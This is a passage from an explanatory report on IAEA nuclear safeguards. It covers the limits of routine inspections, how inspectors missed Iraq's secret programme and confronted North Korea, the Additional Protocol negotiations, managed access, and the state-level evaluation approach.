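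These devices indicate that something may have happened, but they don't stop anyone from removing material. The cause is often ordinary, such as a power cut or an accident with a forklift truck, and the IAEA does not treat a broken seal as proof that material has gone. Inspectors settle the matter by measuring the contents again, which they can do only if the state lets them in.

### What routine inspectors may not do

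Much of INFCIRC/153 limits what inspectors may do. When governments negotiated it, countries with large civil nuclear industries, including West Germany and Japan, feared that inspections would interrupt production or reveal their designs to competitors. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* gives the resulting rules. Safeguards must avoid undue interference in peaceful nuclear work, and the agency may request only the information it needs. If a design is especially sensitive, the state can keep the document and require inspectors to read it on the premises. It can also ask the agency to draw a separate balance area around a secret process step, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without seeing the process itself.

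The most important limit on routine inspections is that inspectors have access only to the accounting and operating records and to "strategic points", which the state and the agency agree on in advance. Measurements and cameras at these points should together provide all the information needed for safeguards in normal conditions. During a routine visit, inspectors have no right to enter a nearby building outside the agreed points, even if they have questions about what is in it.

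The state can also reject individual inspectors, though the Board may consider repeated refusals. It normally gets at least 24 hours' notice for plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and a week for most others, although the agency may make some routine inspections unannounced. State officials may accompany the inspectors everywhere as long as this does not delay them. Inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to staff.

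There is also a legal ceiling on inspection effort. For a plant like this one, it is 30 × √E person-days a year, where E is roughly the number of kilograms of plutonium the plant handles. If E is 8,000, the ceiling is about 2,700 person-days, enough for seven inspectors to be on site every day of the year. That is nearly a fifth of the time all the agency's inspectors spent in the field in 2023, so the agency's budget is likely to limit inspections before the legal ceiling does. A reactor can receive at most 50 person-days a year, and a place with no more than about 5 kg of plutonium can receive only one routine inspection a year.

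These limits suited the job as governments then understood it. An inspector checking whether a store still holds its plutonium needs access to the store, its records and an accurate instrument, and has little reason to visit anywhere else in the country.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted comprehensive safeguards. Its main declared site was Tuwaitha, a research centre outside Baghdad. Inspectors visited about twice a year, mostly to check the highly enriched uranium fuel for its research reactors. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they checked the fuel again and found all of it in place.

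Meanwhile Iraq had thousands of people working on a secret weapons programme. Its main method of enrichment was electromagnetic separation, in which magnets bend beams of charged uranium atoms. The lighter uranium-235 follows a slightly tighter curve and lands in a separate collector. The United States had used the method in the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient. Iraqi scientists developed it in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, close to the reactors that inspectors visited, and the government built a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Iraq also worked on centrifuges and on the design of the weapon. It had not yet produced enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War stopped the work. Outsiders learned the extent of the programme only from inspections after the war.

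Better accounting at the declared sites would not have exposed the hidden plants. Uranium that a state never declares is missing from the receipts and from both the opening and closing inventories in the balance formula, so the material unaccounted for is the same whether the secret programme holds nothing or a tonne. The accounts also did not reach back to the mine, because the full procedures of INFCIRC/153 begin only when uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Iraq recovered uranium from its own phosphate ore, so it had a supply that no foreign exporter's report would reveal.

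The inspectors' instructions also kept them away from the evidence, because the agency then checked little beyond declared material. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, writes that only after the discovery in Iraq did the agency take seriously the idea that a state might accept inspections and still hide facilities. At Tuwaitha the strategic points were in the declared buildings, and routine inspections did not extend to the others.

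Some of what Iraq did was within the inspectors' reach. Iraq secretly irradiated some uranium in a reactor under safeguards and separated a few grams of plutonium. Safeguards are supposed to detect this kind of misuse of a declared plant, but the amount was around a thousandth of a significant quantity. After invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash programme to make one bomb from the reactor fuel that inspectors had been checking. The war ended this before Iraq could finish. Inspectors would have found the fuel missing at their next visit, but visits were about six months apart and the conversion time was only weeks, so they might have found out too late. Iraq therefore exposed a weakness in timeliness too, although the larger failure was in where inspectors looked.

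Little of this would have shown up in the agency's own measures. Roberts concluded that in the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity, the agency appeared formally to meet its timeliness goals every time but detected violations only in North Korea. He also says that the agency rarely met the goals overall, which is hard to reconcile with figures from FDD (2017), a Washington think tank. FDD reports that in 2000 the agency fully met its timeliness goals at 85% of the 276 facilities holding plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and its quantity goals at 88%. Whichever account is more accurate, such scores measure how well inspectors covered the plants on their list, so an undeclared plant like Tarmiya would not have lowered a state's score.

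Iraq's choice of a secret supply chain is only weak evidence that checks on its declared fuel had blocked the easier route of diverting that fuel. The fuel was enough for about one bomb, and a government that wanted an arsenal would have needed enrichment plants anyway. The reforms that followed dealt mainly with where inspectors may go and what information they may use, because more accurate measurements at the declared site, Tuwaitha, would not have revealed the secret enrichment plant at Tarmiya.

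## On what grounds may inspectors go beyond declared sites?

Inspectors gain access in steps, and they need stronger reasons for the higher steps. For a routine visit, they need no reason beyond the agreement. To enter a workshop that holds no nuclear material, they need an unanswered question about the state's declaration. To enter a place the government insists on keeping closed, they may need a vote of the Board of Governors or an order from the Security Council. The rules for every step except the last come from INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive agreements, and INFCIRC/540, the model Additional Protocol. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints both.

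| Kind of access | Trigger | Notice | Places | State's chance to explain first | If the state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc inspection | A new agreement, a change since the state's first report, or an international shipment | One week; 24 hours for shipments | Places where the first report, or inspections to check it, indicate nuclear material; notified shipments | None required | The Board can demand access or report the state |
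| Routine inspection | The agreement itself | 24 hours or one week; some visits unannounced | Agreed strategic points and records | None required | As above |
| Complementary access at nuclear sites, uranium mines and closed plants | The protocol itself | 24 hours; two hours or less on a site that inspectors are already visiting | Any place on the site; the declared mine or former plant | Only if the IAEA has a question | As above |
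| Complementary access elsewhere | A question or inconsistency | 24 hours | Declared research and manufacturing; any other place, for environmental samples | Yes, unless delay would defeat the purpose | A state "unable" to give access must try to satisfy the IAEA another way; then as above |
| Special inspection | A loss that the state reports, or information that the IAEA finds inadequate | As soon as possible after consultation | Extra places or information, in agreement with the state | Yes, in the consultation | The Board considers the dispute, or arbitrators settle it |
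| Board demand | The Board decides that action is "essential and urgent" | None; the state must act without delay | Whatever the Board's demand covers | Before any adverse finding, the state may reassure the Board | Report to the Security Council |
| Security Council mandate | The Council finds a threat to international peace | As the Council decides | As the Council decides | As the Council decides | Sanctions or force |

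The Additional Protocol has no penalties of its own. Its Article 1 applies the provisions of the safeguards agreement to the Protocol wherever they are relevant and compatible, so the same Board applies the same rules to a state that blocks complementary access as to one that turns away a routine inspector.

A Security Council mandate rests on a different legal basis. After the 1991 Gulf War, Resolution 687 gave inspectors in Iraq far wider rights than any safeguards agreement does. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) point out in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history written at the US Brookhaven National Laboratory, that these inspections took place outside the safeguards system. Iraq had little choice after its defeat, so the case is a poor guide to what other states would accept.

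### When the state's information is not adequate

INFCIRC/153 allows a special inspection on two grounds. The first is a report from the state that it may have lost material, or that a container has changed so that someone could have removed some. The second is a judgment by the IAEA that what it has learned from the state and from routine inspections is "not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". This second ground is broad, because the agency makes the judgment itself and does not have to show that the state has broken any rule.

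The procedure gives inspectors much less freedom. The agency and the state must consult at once, and the agency may then enter additional places "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the state can take the question to the Board and either side can ask for arbitration, which could give the state time to remove anything it wants to hide. Each side names one arbitrator, those two choose a third, and the president of the International Court of Justice can fill a seat left empty for 30 days.

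Paragraph 18 of the model closes this gap. If the Board decides that an action is essential and urgent for verifying that nobody has diverted nuclear material, it can call on the state to take that action without delay, even while a dispute procedure is under way. If the state still refuses, the Board can find under paragraph 19 that the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, and report this to the Security Council. The state cannot take that finding to arbitration. The agency therefore decides when to request access, and the Board can overrule the state's objections, but neither can force the state to let inspectors in.

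### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea tested this procedure within a year of accepting safeguards. Its agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992, and in mid-1992 inspectors began ad hoc inspections to check its first report to the IAEA on its nuclear material. The declared plants at Yongbyon included a small reactor and a large reprocessing plant, which North Korea called a "radiochemical laboratory". The North Korean authorities said the reactor had never discharged any fuel except a few dozen damaged elements, which they had reprocessed once, obtaining less than 100 grams of plutonium. That is about an eightieth of what the IAEA considers enough for a bomb.

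The inspectors sampled the plutonium and wiped the surfaces of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff had handled it. Such samples can show when an operator separated the plutonium, because reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again. After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241, and after three years about 16. Plutonium of several different ages therefore means that the operator separated plutonium several times. Rosenthal and colleagues report that the agency's analysis pointed to several reprocessing campaigns, where North Korea had declared one.

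The samples showed that the account was wrong, but not how much plutonium it omitted. The United States suspected that North Korea had removed as much as a full load of fuel from the reactor in 1989 and reprocessed it. The US gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures near the reprocessing plant, which looked like radioactive waste stores that someone had tried to disguise. The amount of waste from reprocessing is proportional to the amount of fuel reprocessed, so samples from these structures could have helped determine whether North Korea had grams or kilograms of plutonium.

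North Korea refused access, saying the buildings were military and had nothing to do with reprocessing. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then Director General, formally requested a special inspection. When North Korea rejected the request, he took the matter to the Board and showed the governors the American images. They were "stunned to silence", according to Rosenthal and colleagues. The Board then used paragraph 18 for the first time to demand a special inspection. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board found the country in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

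The Council called on North Korea to comply but failed to compel it. North Korea and the United States then negotiated a deal in 1994 to freeze the Yongbyon plants under IAEA supervision. Inspectors did not get into the two suspected waste stores.

The agency succeeded in detecting the suspect activity with only an ordinary comprehensive agreement, but it had some luck. The activity had taken place in or beside plants that North Korea had just declared, so inspectors could take their first samples during ad hoc visits. A secret plant in another province would have left no dust in the declared glove boxes, and the agency would have had only the photographs and a much weaker case to put to the Board.

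### Why special inspections are so rare

Before North Korea, the IAEA had carried out one special inspection, in Romania, where a new government asked it to clear up what the previous one had done. These are the two cases usually cited, and inspectors got in only in Romania, which wanted them there. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been an undeclared reactor. The agency repeatedly asked Syria for further access but did not invoke its right to a special inspection, and the Board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011 without one.

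In February 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to special inspections but said they "should only occur on rare occasions". Rosenthal and colleagues note that the governors may have expected few violations, or may have wanted the agency to try everything else first even when it suspected one. Inspectors and governments came to treat a special inspection as a confrontation for which the Director General needed a compelling case, although INFCIRC/153 requires only that the agency's information be inadequate.

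A compelling case for a special inspection usually needs evidence about a particular place, which the agency often lacks. At least one government suspected Iraq's enrichment site at Tarmiya before the Gulf War. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have done much with that lead, because it would have needed far stronger evidence to justify a special inspection.

The request also carries a risk for the agency. If the state refuses and the Security Council does nothing effective, as happened with North Korea, other governments learn that they can refuse without serious consequences. A Director General who expects that outcome has good reason to keep negotiating for a voluntary visit. But the longer the right goes unused, the more the next request looks like an accusation, and the harder it is to make. This is probably the strongest argument for giving inspectors a lesser form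 of access that they can use often without accusing anyone.

### Does the basic agreement cover what a state leaves out?

The argument over access stemmed from a legal dispute about what the IAEA is supposed to verify. A declaration is correct if the material it lists is there, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Everyone agrees that a comprehensive agreement lets the agency verify correctness. Governments have disagreed about whether it also lets the agency verify completeness and, if so, what inspectors may do to check.

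The case for completeness starts with the opening paragraphs of INFCIRC/153. The state accepts safeguards on "all" nuclear material in "all" its peaceful activities, and the agency has the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to it. Neither paragraph limits this to material the state has reported. The clause on special inspections also allows access to additional locations, which would be odd if the agency were concerned only with declared plants. At the IAEA's General Conference in September 1991, the United States argued that the standard agreement had long provided for special inspections of undeclared facilities.

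In March 1995 Spain also invoked the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its terms and in the light of its purpose. Spain reasoned that if the purpose is to stop governments turning nuclear material into weapons, measures that serve it should be acceptable even if nobody listed them in 1971. At the same meeting the Board decided that the safeguards system should provide for verifying "the correctness and completeness of States' declarations". The agency had by then already examined completeness in North Korea and South Africa.

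Those who read the agreement narrowly rely on other words in the same paragraphs. The agency must apply safeguards "in accordance with the terms of the Agreement", and only to verify that material "is not diverted". Those terms deal almost entirely with declared material. Inspectors on routine inspections may go only to strategic points. The agency's technical conclusion is a figure for material unaccounted for in each area of a plant, which does not include material that was never recorded. Egypt argued in March 1995 that for legal reasons the Board should prefer a restrictive interpretation.

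A further objection concerns who may interpret a safeguards agreement. Each is a treaty between the IAEA and a particular state, so one side cannot enlarge it by passing a resolution. The Secretariat accepted much of this. The second volume of the Brookhaven history (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) records the Secretariat's warning that it should not read more authority into the agreements than they clearly implied. Sceptics can also ask why governments spent years negotiating an Additional Protocol if the agency already had the powers it needed.

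The broad reading is stronger on what the agency's task is. If safeguards covered only what a state reported, a government could escape them by not reporting, and the word "all" would add nothing. The narrow reading is stronger on what powers the agency has, because a duty to look for hidden material does not by itself entitle an inspector to enter any building. The Secretariat made a similar distinction in May 1995, when it separated the proposals it could carry out under existing agreements from those that needed new consent. The first group included taking environmental samples at places where inspectors already had access, and the Board accepted this sampling that year.

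Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the existence of the Additional Protocol suggests, at least politically and perhaps legally, that the agency lacks the protocol's powers in a state that has not accepted one. In such a state, the agency can ask whether the declaration is complete. If the answer does not satisfy it and the state will not volunteer more, the agency can reach an undeclared place only through a special inspection, which it almost never requests.

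### What Articles 4 and 5 allow

The Additional Protocol gives inspectors a more usable route. Under Article 4, the agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the information a state supplies under the protocol. That information covers far more than nuclear material. It includes the buildings on each nuclear site, uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, factories that make centrifuge parts, and plans for the next ten years. The rest of Article 4, together with Article 5, sets out when inspectors may still go and look.

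At nuclear sites, and at declared mines and other places with uranium or thorium that routine inspections do not cover, inspectors may make selective visits to "assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities". They do not first need to find a question or inconsistency in what the state has declared. For example, an inspector who is checking an enrichment plant can look into a shed elsewhere on the site with two hours' notice. At a closed plant, inspectors may have whatever access they need to confirm that it is out of use.

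Elsewhere, the agency needs "a question relating to the correctness and completeness" of the state's information, or an inconsistency in it. Suppose a factory in another city declares that it makes 500 rotors, the spinning tubes inside centrifuges, each year, but the enrichment plant reports receiving 300. The agency must normally let the state explain this inconsistency first. Perhaps the other 200 failed a test and were scrapped. If the explanation does not settle the matter, inspectors can give 24 hours' written notice, with their reasons, and examine the factory's production and shipping records. They can visit before hearing the state's explanation if delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but they may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain.

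Inspectors' rights are narrowest at places that appear in no declaration, such as a warehouse the agency has identified itself. Inspectors may at first only take environmental samples there, and may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples don't settle the question. If the state is "unable" to open the warehouse, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency without delay, at a neighbouring place or by other means. Samples from the building next door may be good evidence of a leaking chemical process, but they would reveal little about a room of sealed equipment that has never held uranium.

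Article 9 also provides for sampling over wide areas to look for traces of a plant at an unknown location. The agency may not ask for this sampling until the Board has approved the method and the arrangements.

The protocol does not define "mechanistically" or "systematically", and some of the governments that negotiated it did not understand the difference, according to Rosenthal and colleagues. They infer that complementary access should not resemble nuclear accountancy, in which inspectors check every balance closely enough to reach a statistical conclusion. The agency may choose which buildings to enter, and the choice need not be random, but it should not work through all of them from a list.

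### How governments bargained over the clauses

These distinctions result from a bargain. In 1993 the agency's advisory group of safeguards experts recommended stronger measures against undeclared activities, and the Secretariat set up Programme 93+2 to develop and test them. By May 1996 the Secretariat had a draft protocol that listed the places where inspectors could go but, for most of them, did not specify a purpose that access had to serve. It left this out deliberately because it feared that a state would hide undeclared work beside declared plants to share their services, as Iraq had done, and that inspectors would have no inconsistency to point to.

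Some of its earlier ideas had already been dropped. It had proposed to verify certain imports, but the final protocol requires states to report exports of specialised nuclear equipment and to confirm imports only on request. The United States had pressed for reports on equipment with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, but governments dropped that too before the formal negotiation began.

From July 1996 all IAEA members could help negotiate the text in Committee 24. Japan, which has a large nuclear industry, proposed allowing access "only for the purpose of resolving questions and inconsistencies". Brazil, Argentina, Belgium, Egypt and Cuba also favoured similar limits, and Brazil wanted any inconsistency to be "significant". These countries worried about cost, intrusion and legal obstacles. Governments already regulated nuclear sites heavily, but a private workshop or university laboratory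 might have a constitutional right to keep inspectors out. The committee used the phrase "every reasonable effort" to address this legal problem.

Germany was also reluctant. Rosenthal and colleagues cite the analyst Oliver Meier, who wrote that it took a personal call from President Clinton to Chancellor Kohl to change Germany's position. On the other side, Australia, Greece, Sweden, New Zealand and Denmark argued that inspectors also needed access when nothing looked wrong. The United States wanted largely unrestricted access at nuclear sites and warned that the agency would be "fighting the last war" if it could not also deal with undeclared sites. The Secretariat responded to fears of abuse by pointing out that it had no record of abuse and that the Board could restrain it.

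In October 1996 the committee's chairman found the compromise, which was to divide places by whether they held nuclear material. Inspectors could look for undeclared activity at places that held it without first having a question to resolve, but they needed one to do so elsewhere. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, governments probably accepted this because the places with nuclear material were mostly under state control already, while the rest were mostly private. In January 1997 Germany supplied the ban on mechanistic or systematic verification. It also suggested choosing places by random sampling, but the United States opposed this because it wanted inspectors to be able to select them.

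States that wanted tighter limits lost two arguments that matter in practice. The committee refused to require a "significant" inconsistency, because a government could then have contested every request by calling the inconsistency trivial. It also kept the word "completeness", so inspectors can ask about omissions from a declaration as well as errors in it.

The other half of the trade concerned the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Germany and Japan did not want their industries to carry burdens that competitors in those countries escaped, so they insisted on "a certain degree of parallelism". When the Board approved the protocol on 15 May 1997, each of the five announced what it would accept. The United States promised to accept every measure except where national security was directly involved. France and Britain offered measures, including complementary access, for activities that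 involved states without nuclear weapons. Russia and China made similar offers without complementary access. These commitments could add little to the search for secret weapons programmes, but Rosenthal and colleagues think the Board could not have reached consensus without them.

### Managed access

A government that complies with the treaty may still have things it wants to keep from inspectors. Article 7 of the protocol therefore lets it ask for managed access on three grounds: to stop the spread of information that would help others build weapons, to meet safety or security rules, or to protect commercial secrets. It can name the places concerned in advance, when it files its declaration.

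In a centrifuge factory, for example, the host might cover the machines that shape the rotors, switch off computer screens and lead inspectors along an agreed route. The inspectors could still wipe surfaces for uranium dust, measure radiation and compare the number of finished rotors with the shipping records. These checks would show whether the factory had handled undeclared uranium without revealing how to make a rotor.

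The arrangements may not prevent the agency from doing what is necessary for "credible assurance of the absence of undeclared nuclear materials and activities" at that place, or from resolving the question that prompted the visit. Brazil tried to remove this condition from an early draft, but no other state joined it. Removing it would have allowed a host to cover what inspectors had come to see.

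Article 7 does not specify who decides when a cover hides too much. An inspector may believe a curtain hides undeclared equipment, while the host state says it protects a patented process. They can try to agree on another test, such as a sample from behind the curtain or a look through a small opening. If they fail, the dispute goes back to consultation and then to the Board, whose members must judge from Vienna whether the state is protecting a trade secret or obstructing an inspection.

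## How does the IAEA judge a whole state rather than a single plant?

Every state with a safeguards agreement in force has a state evaluation group, a team of IAEA safeguards staff who assess everything the agency knows about that country. Part of the group's job is to notice inconsistencies in what the state has told the agency. Someone in Vienna usually has to find one before inspectors can ask to see a workshop that holds no nuclear material. The agency produced its first state evaluation report in 1995. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains the method to governments at length. The Secretariat wrote it after many governments had questioned the method.

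### How a group reaches its conclusion

Most of what the group reads comes from the state or from the agency's own work there. The state supplies its accounts of nuclear material, the drawings of its plants and, if it has an Additional Protocol, its reports on research, mines and factories. Inspectors add their measurements, camera records and sample results. The group also uses scientific papers, news reports, trade data, satellite images and information from third parties, including foreign intelligence services.

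The group then checks whether all this is consistent. Suppose a state reports that it closed a uranium mine in 2019, but a recent satellite image shows fresh waste heaps beside the mill, and in a paper, two of the state's chemists thank the mill for samples they received in 2023. The company may just be cleaning up the site, so this evidence doesn't prove a violation. The group would ask the state to explain, and inspectors could visit the mine under the Additional Protocol. The inspectors would report their findings to the group, which might close the question or ask another.

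The agency draws a conclusion for each state once a year. It must first carry out enough inspections and other checks, and deal with every anomaly, question and inconsistency it has identified. It can then draw the conclusion if it has found nothing that "in its judgement, would constitute a safeguards concern". The Director General presents the results to the Board of Governors in an annual report.

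The agency has changed the wording of its conclusions as its searches have widened. Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues trace the changes in *IAEA Safeguards*, a paper from a dialogue between Russian and American experts. In its early reports, the agency generally stated that nobody had diverted any material under safeguards, or that it had accounted for all of it. In its statement for 1991, after the discovery in Iraq, it admitted that states could break their agreements undetected, particularly at undeclared plants. In its report for 1999, it stated for the first time that it had also found no indication of undeclared material or activities in two states.

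### Working out the paths to a bomb

IAEA staff decide what to look for by carrying out an acquisition path analysis. They list the technically plausible ways a state could obtain nuclear material for a weapon, break each path into steps, and set the goal of detecting each step. The analysis does not cover the design or assembly of the weapon.

The IAEA gives the example of a state with a research reactor and a conversion plant, which changes uranium from one chemical form to another. The state might take uranium from the conversion plant, secretly shape it into pieces called targets, put them in the reactor to make plutonium, and extract the plutonium in a secret plant. Inspectors could detect the missing uranium and the misuse of the reactor at the declared plants, but they would have to look elsewhere to detect the making of the targets and the extraction of the plutonium.

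The table below adds a power reactor to this state and includes two more paths. All the times are invented, and each path ends with enough metal for one bomb.

| Path | Steps | Secret preparation | Time from first handling the material to having the metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel | Take fuel from the power reactor's storage pond; extract the plutonium secretly; make metal | 18 months to build an extraction plant | 2 months |
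| Targets | Take uranium from the conversion plant; make targets; irradiate them in the research reactor; extract the plutonium; make metal | 12 months to build a small extraction plant | 24 months, nearly all of it in the reactor |
| Secret enrichment | Mine uranium secretly; convert it; enrich it in secret centrifuges; make metal | 48 months to build the plants | 12 months |

The spent-fuel path takes 20 months in all, but a state could build the extraction plant first and leave the fuel alone until the plant was ready. Inspectors who counted the fuel once a year might then arrive ten months after the state had its metal, so they would need to count about every two months to find the theft in time. If they had good grounds for thinking that no extraction plant existed, a yearly count would be enough. The state would have to build the plant after taking the fuel, and inspectors would discover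 the theft at least eight months before the metal was ready.

On the target path, a yearly check of the research reactor would reveal the misuse before the state had made much more than half the plutonium. The timing of visits to declared plants makes no difference to detecting secret enrichment, but the agency would have up to five years to notice someone buying centrifuge parts, putting up an unexplained building or leaving traces of uranium.

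Staff also have to divide their effort between the paths. Suppose that each step has its own chance of coming to light and that these chances are independent. A path then stays secret only if the agency misses every step:

chance of detecting a path = 1 − (chance of missing the first step × chance of missing the next × …).

Suppose that on the spent-fuel path the agency has a 90% chance of detecting the theft, 30% the extraction and 10% the metal-making. Its chance of detecting at least one step is then 1 − (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9), or about 94%. For secret enrichment, suppose the chances are 20% for the mine, 20% for the conversion, 40% for the centrifuges and 10% for the metal-making. The chance of detecting at least one step is then 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9), or about 65%, so a government that wanted to avoid discovery would choose secret enrichment.

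Now suppose the agency checks the spent fuel less thoroughly and uses the time saved to look for secret centrifuges. Its chance of catching the theft falls from 90% to 60%, while its chance of finding the centrifuges rises from 40% to 60%. Its overall chance of detection would then be 75% on the spent-fuel path and 77% on the secret enrichment path. The state's best chance of escaping notice on these two paths would drop from 35% to 25%, even though inspectors would do less at the declared reactor.

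A better search for extraction plants would help against both plutonium paths, and the IAEA gives more priority to a goal that covers several paths. It also considers the state's technical capabilities, how easily someone could make a weapon from the material, and whether the agency can pursue the goal effectively. Real planning is much less exact than the sums above, because nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of finding a secret plant.

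### Why the agency considers only plausible paths

The Safeguards Criteria, the checklist inspectors have used since the late 1980s, did not require them to judge each country as a whole. This had the advantage of treating every state alike, but it was wasteful. Inspectors scheduled visits to a country with one reactor and hardly any chemical industry as though it might have a secret extraction plant ready.

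Once IAEA staff began to look at whole states, they could not examine every possible path to a nuclear weapon. Four sources of uranium, five enrichment methods and three ways of making metal give 60 combinations, not counting plutonium. Many of these require skills or equipment that the state lacks, so staff examine only the paths that are plausible for that state.

The Secretariat insists that the analysis involves no judgment about whether a state intends to follow any path. That is fair when staff list what a country's engineers could build, but harder to defend when they leave out a method because it is slow or outdated, since they are then predicting that the government would not choose it. In 1989 a careful analyst might well have left out electromagnetic separation, which Iraq was secretly developing. A looser test of plausibility would have kept it in, but staff would also have had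 to cover other unlikely methods in every country.

The test also tends to bring more scrutiny to technically advanced states, because a country with good engineers and a large chemical industry has more plausible paths than a poor one, however well it has behaved.

### How confidence leads to fewer inspections

For a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, the evaluation can lead to the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material, declared or not, remained in peaceful activities. To draw this conclusion, the agency must have found no indication that the state diverted declared material or had undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the country. The agency reviews the conclusion every year and can decline to renew it.

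A state that receives the broader conclusion can usually expect fewer routine inspections, under an arrangement called integrated safeguards. Hibbs and colleagues explain that as the agency becomes more confident that a state has no secret plants for turning declared material into weapons material, it can check the declared material less intensively. In the example above, it would count the spent fuel once a year instead of every two months. The agency builds this confidence by following up unresolved questions across the country.

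In 2014 the agency had such arrangements in 53 states, including Japan, Germany and Canada, which have large nuclear industries, and Libya, which had given up a secret weapons programme about ten years earlier. A state with a bad record can therefore earn the same treatment as one that has never caused concern.

A mistake in the evaluation can also weaken the routine checks. If the group has overlooked an extraction plant, inspectors will count the spent fuel too seldom in the country where the delay matters most. The yearly review may not catch the mistake, because the group may be relying on the same information that failed to reveal the plant.

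Inspectors can reduce this risk by making their visits unpredictable, so that nobody can plan a theft for the day after a count. By 2014 the agency had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 states. It also received remote data from 278 camera and radiation systems, which can show that someone has moved fuel between visits. These measures cover only declared facilities, but a state taking the spent-fuel path has to get its material from one of them.

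### How many states have the broader conclusion

In 2024, 137 states had both agreements in force. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them, including Morocco for the first time. For another 61, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful activities, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. It drew no conclusion for the remaining state, which still had the original small quantities protocol, according to a summary by JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency. Of the 75 states with the broader conclusion, 71 were under integrated safeguards.

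The number of states with the broader conclusion did not grow in 2025. According to El Balad's account of the agency's annual statement, 75 of 138 states had it and 63 were still under evaluation. A state may still be under evaluation because its Additional Protocol came into force only recently or because the agency has routine questions to settle, so it is not necessarily under suspicion. For another 32 states, which had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, the agency concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use.

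Even this narrower finding depends on access. In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that without reports on its damaged plants and access to check them, it could not conclude that declared material had not been diverted. By June, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had reported in a joint statement that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the declared material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026).

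### The dispute over the state-level concept

The agency considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole, a practice it calls the state-level concept. It began to tailor its inspections to individual states in 2001 and has used the term since 2004. At first it drew up tailored plans only for states with the broader conclusion, which could expect fewer visits as a result. In 2010 it planned to extend them to all states with comprehensive agreements, including those that had less to gain.

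In September 2012 the General Conference asked the Secretariat to explain the concept. The Board had so many questions about the first report, issued in August 2013, that staff held six technical meetings with governments in 2014 before issuing the longer document that August. Russia was the most prominent critic, though the concept had little bearing on its own plants because it is a recognised weapon state with only a voluntary offer agreement.

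Russia and other critics objected to the use of intelligence that nobody had authenticated. A foreign government may want to discredit the state it is reporting on, and it rarely hands over everything it has, to protect its sources. The accused state must then answer a charge without being able to examine the evidence. The Secretariat replied that the concept introduced no new types of information. It said the "overwhelming majority" of information would still come from states and the agency's own activities, and that staff would rigorously review everything else and ask the state for clarification where appropriate. It could also have cited Article VIII of the IAEA's Statute, which asks members to give the agency whatever information they judge helpful.

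A small amount of intelligence can have a large effect, so the point about the "overwhelming majority" does not answer the objection. American satellite images were a small part of what the agency knew about North Korea in 1993, but they were central to its case for a special inspection. The promise of rigorous review is a better answer, and the agency has shown that it can detect a forgery. In early 2003 it received documents that appeared to show Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. Staff compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government, and in March the Director General told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

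The agency could show that the Niger documents were forged because it had genuine letters to compare them with. It may have nothing to check a defector's account against, or a satellite image of a roof. It is safest to use such information as a lead that helps staff decide where to look, and to base the finding on samples, records or images they have obtained themselves. The Secretariat promised something close to this in 2014, when it wrote that conclusions would rest on the agency's own verification activities and findings. This would protect a state against a false finding, though it might still have to admit inspectors or answer questions because of a false report.

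Critics also feared that tailored plans would lead to unequal treatment, since two similar plants might receive different inspections because they were in different countries. The IAEA answered with what it called an exhaustive list of six factors that it may consider:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn
- the state's nuclear fuel cycle and technical capabilities
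- the competence of the national or regional authority that keeps the accounts
- the agency's ability to use particular measures there, such as remote monitoring
- the state's cooperation with the agency
- the agency's past experience of applying safeguards in the state

The Secretariat ruled out political considerations and promised uniform procedures for all states with the same type of agreement. A committee reviews each new plan. Most of the factors are fairly easy to check. Anyone can look up which agreements a state has signed, and an engineer can tell whether its cameras can send pictures to Vienna. Cooperation is more a matter of opinion. A government that insists on the limits in INFCIRC/153 is using its rights, but inspectors may find it uncooperative. An old dispute could also count against a state twice, under both cooperation and past experience.

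Identical checklists were not entirely fair either, because under the Safeguards Criteria a state with many plants received many inspections even after decades without a problem. Treating states somewhat differently is therefore defensible if the agency can give a technical reason, but a government cannot easily test that reason without seeing the plans.

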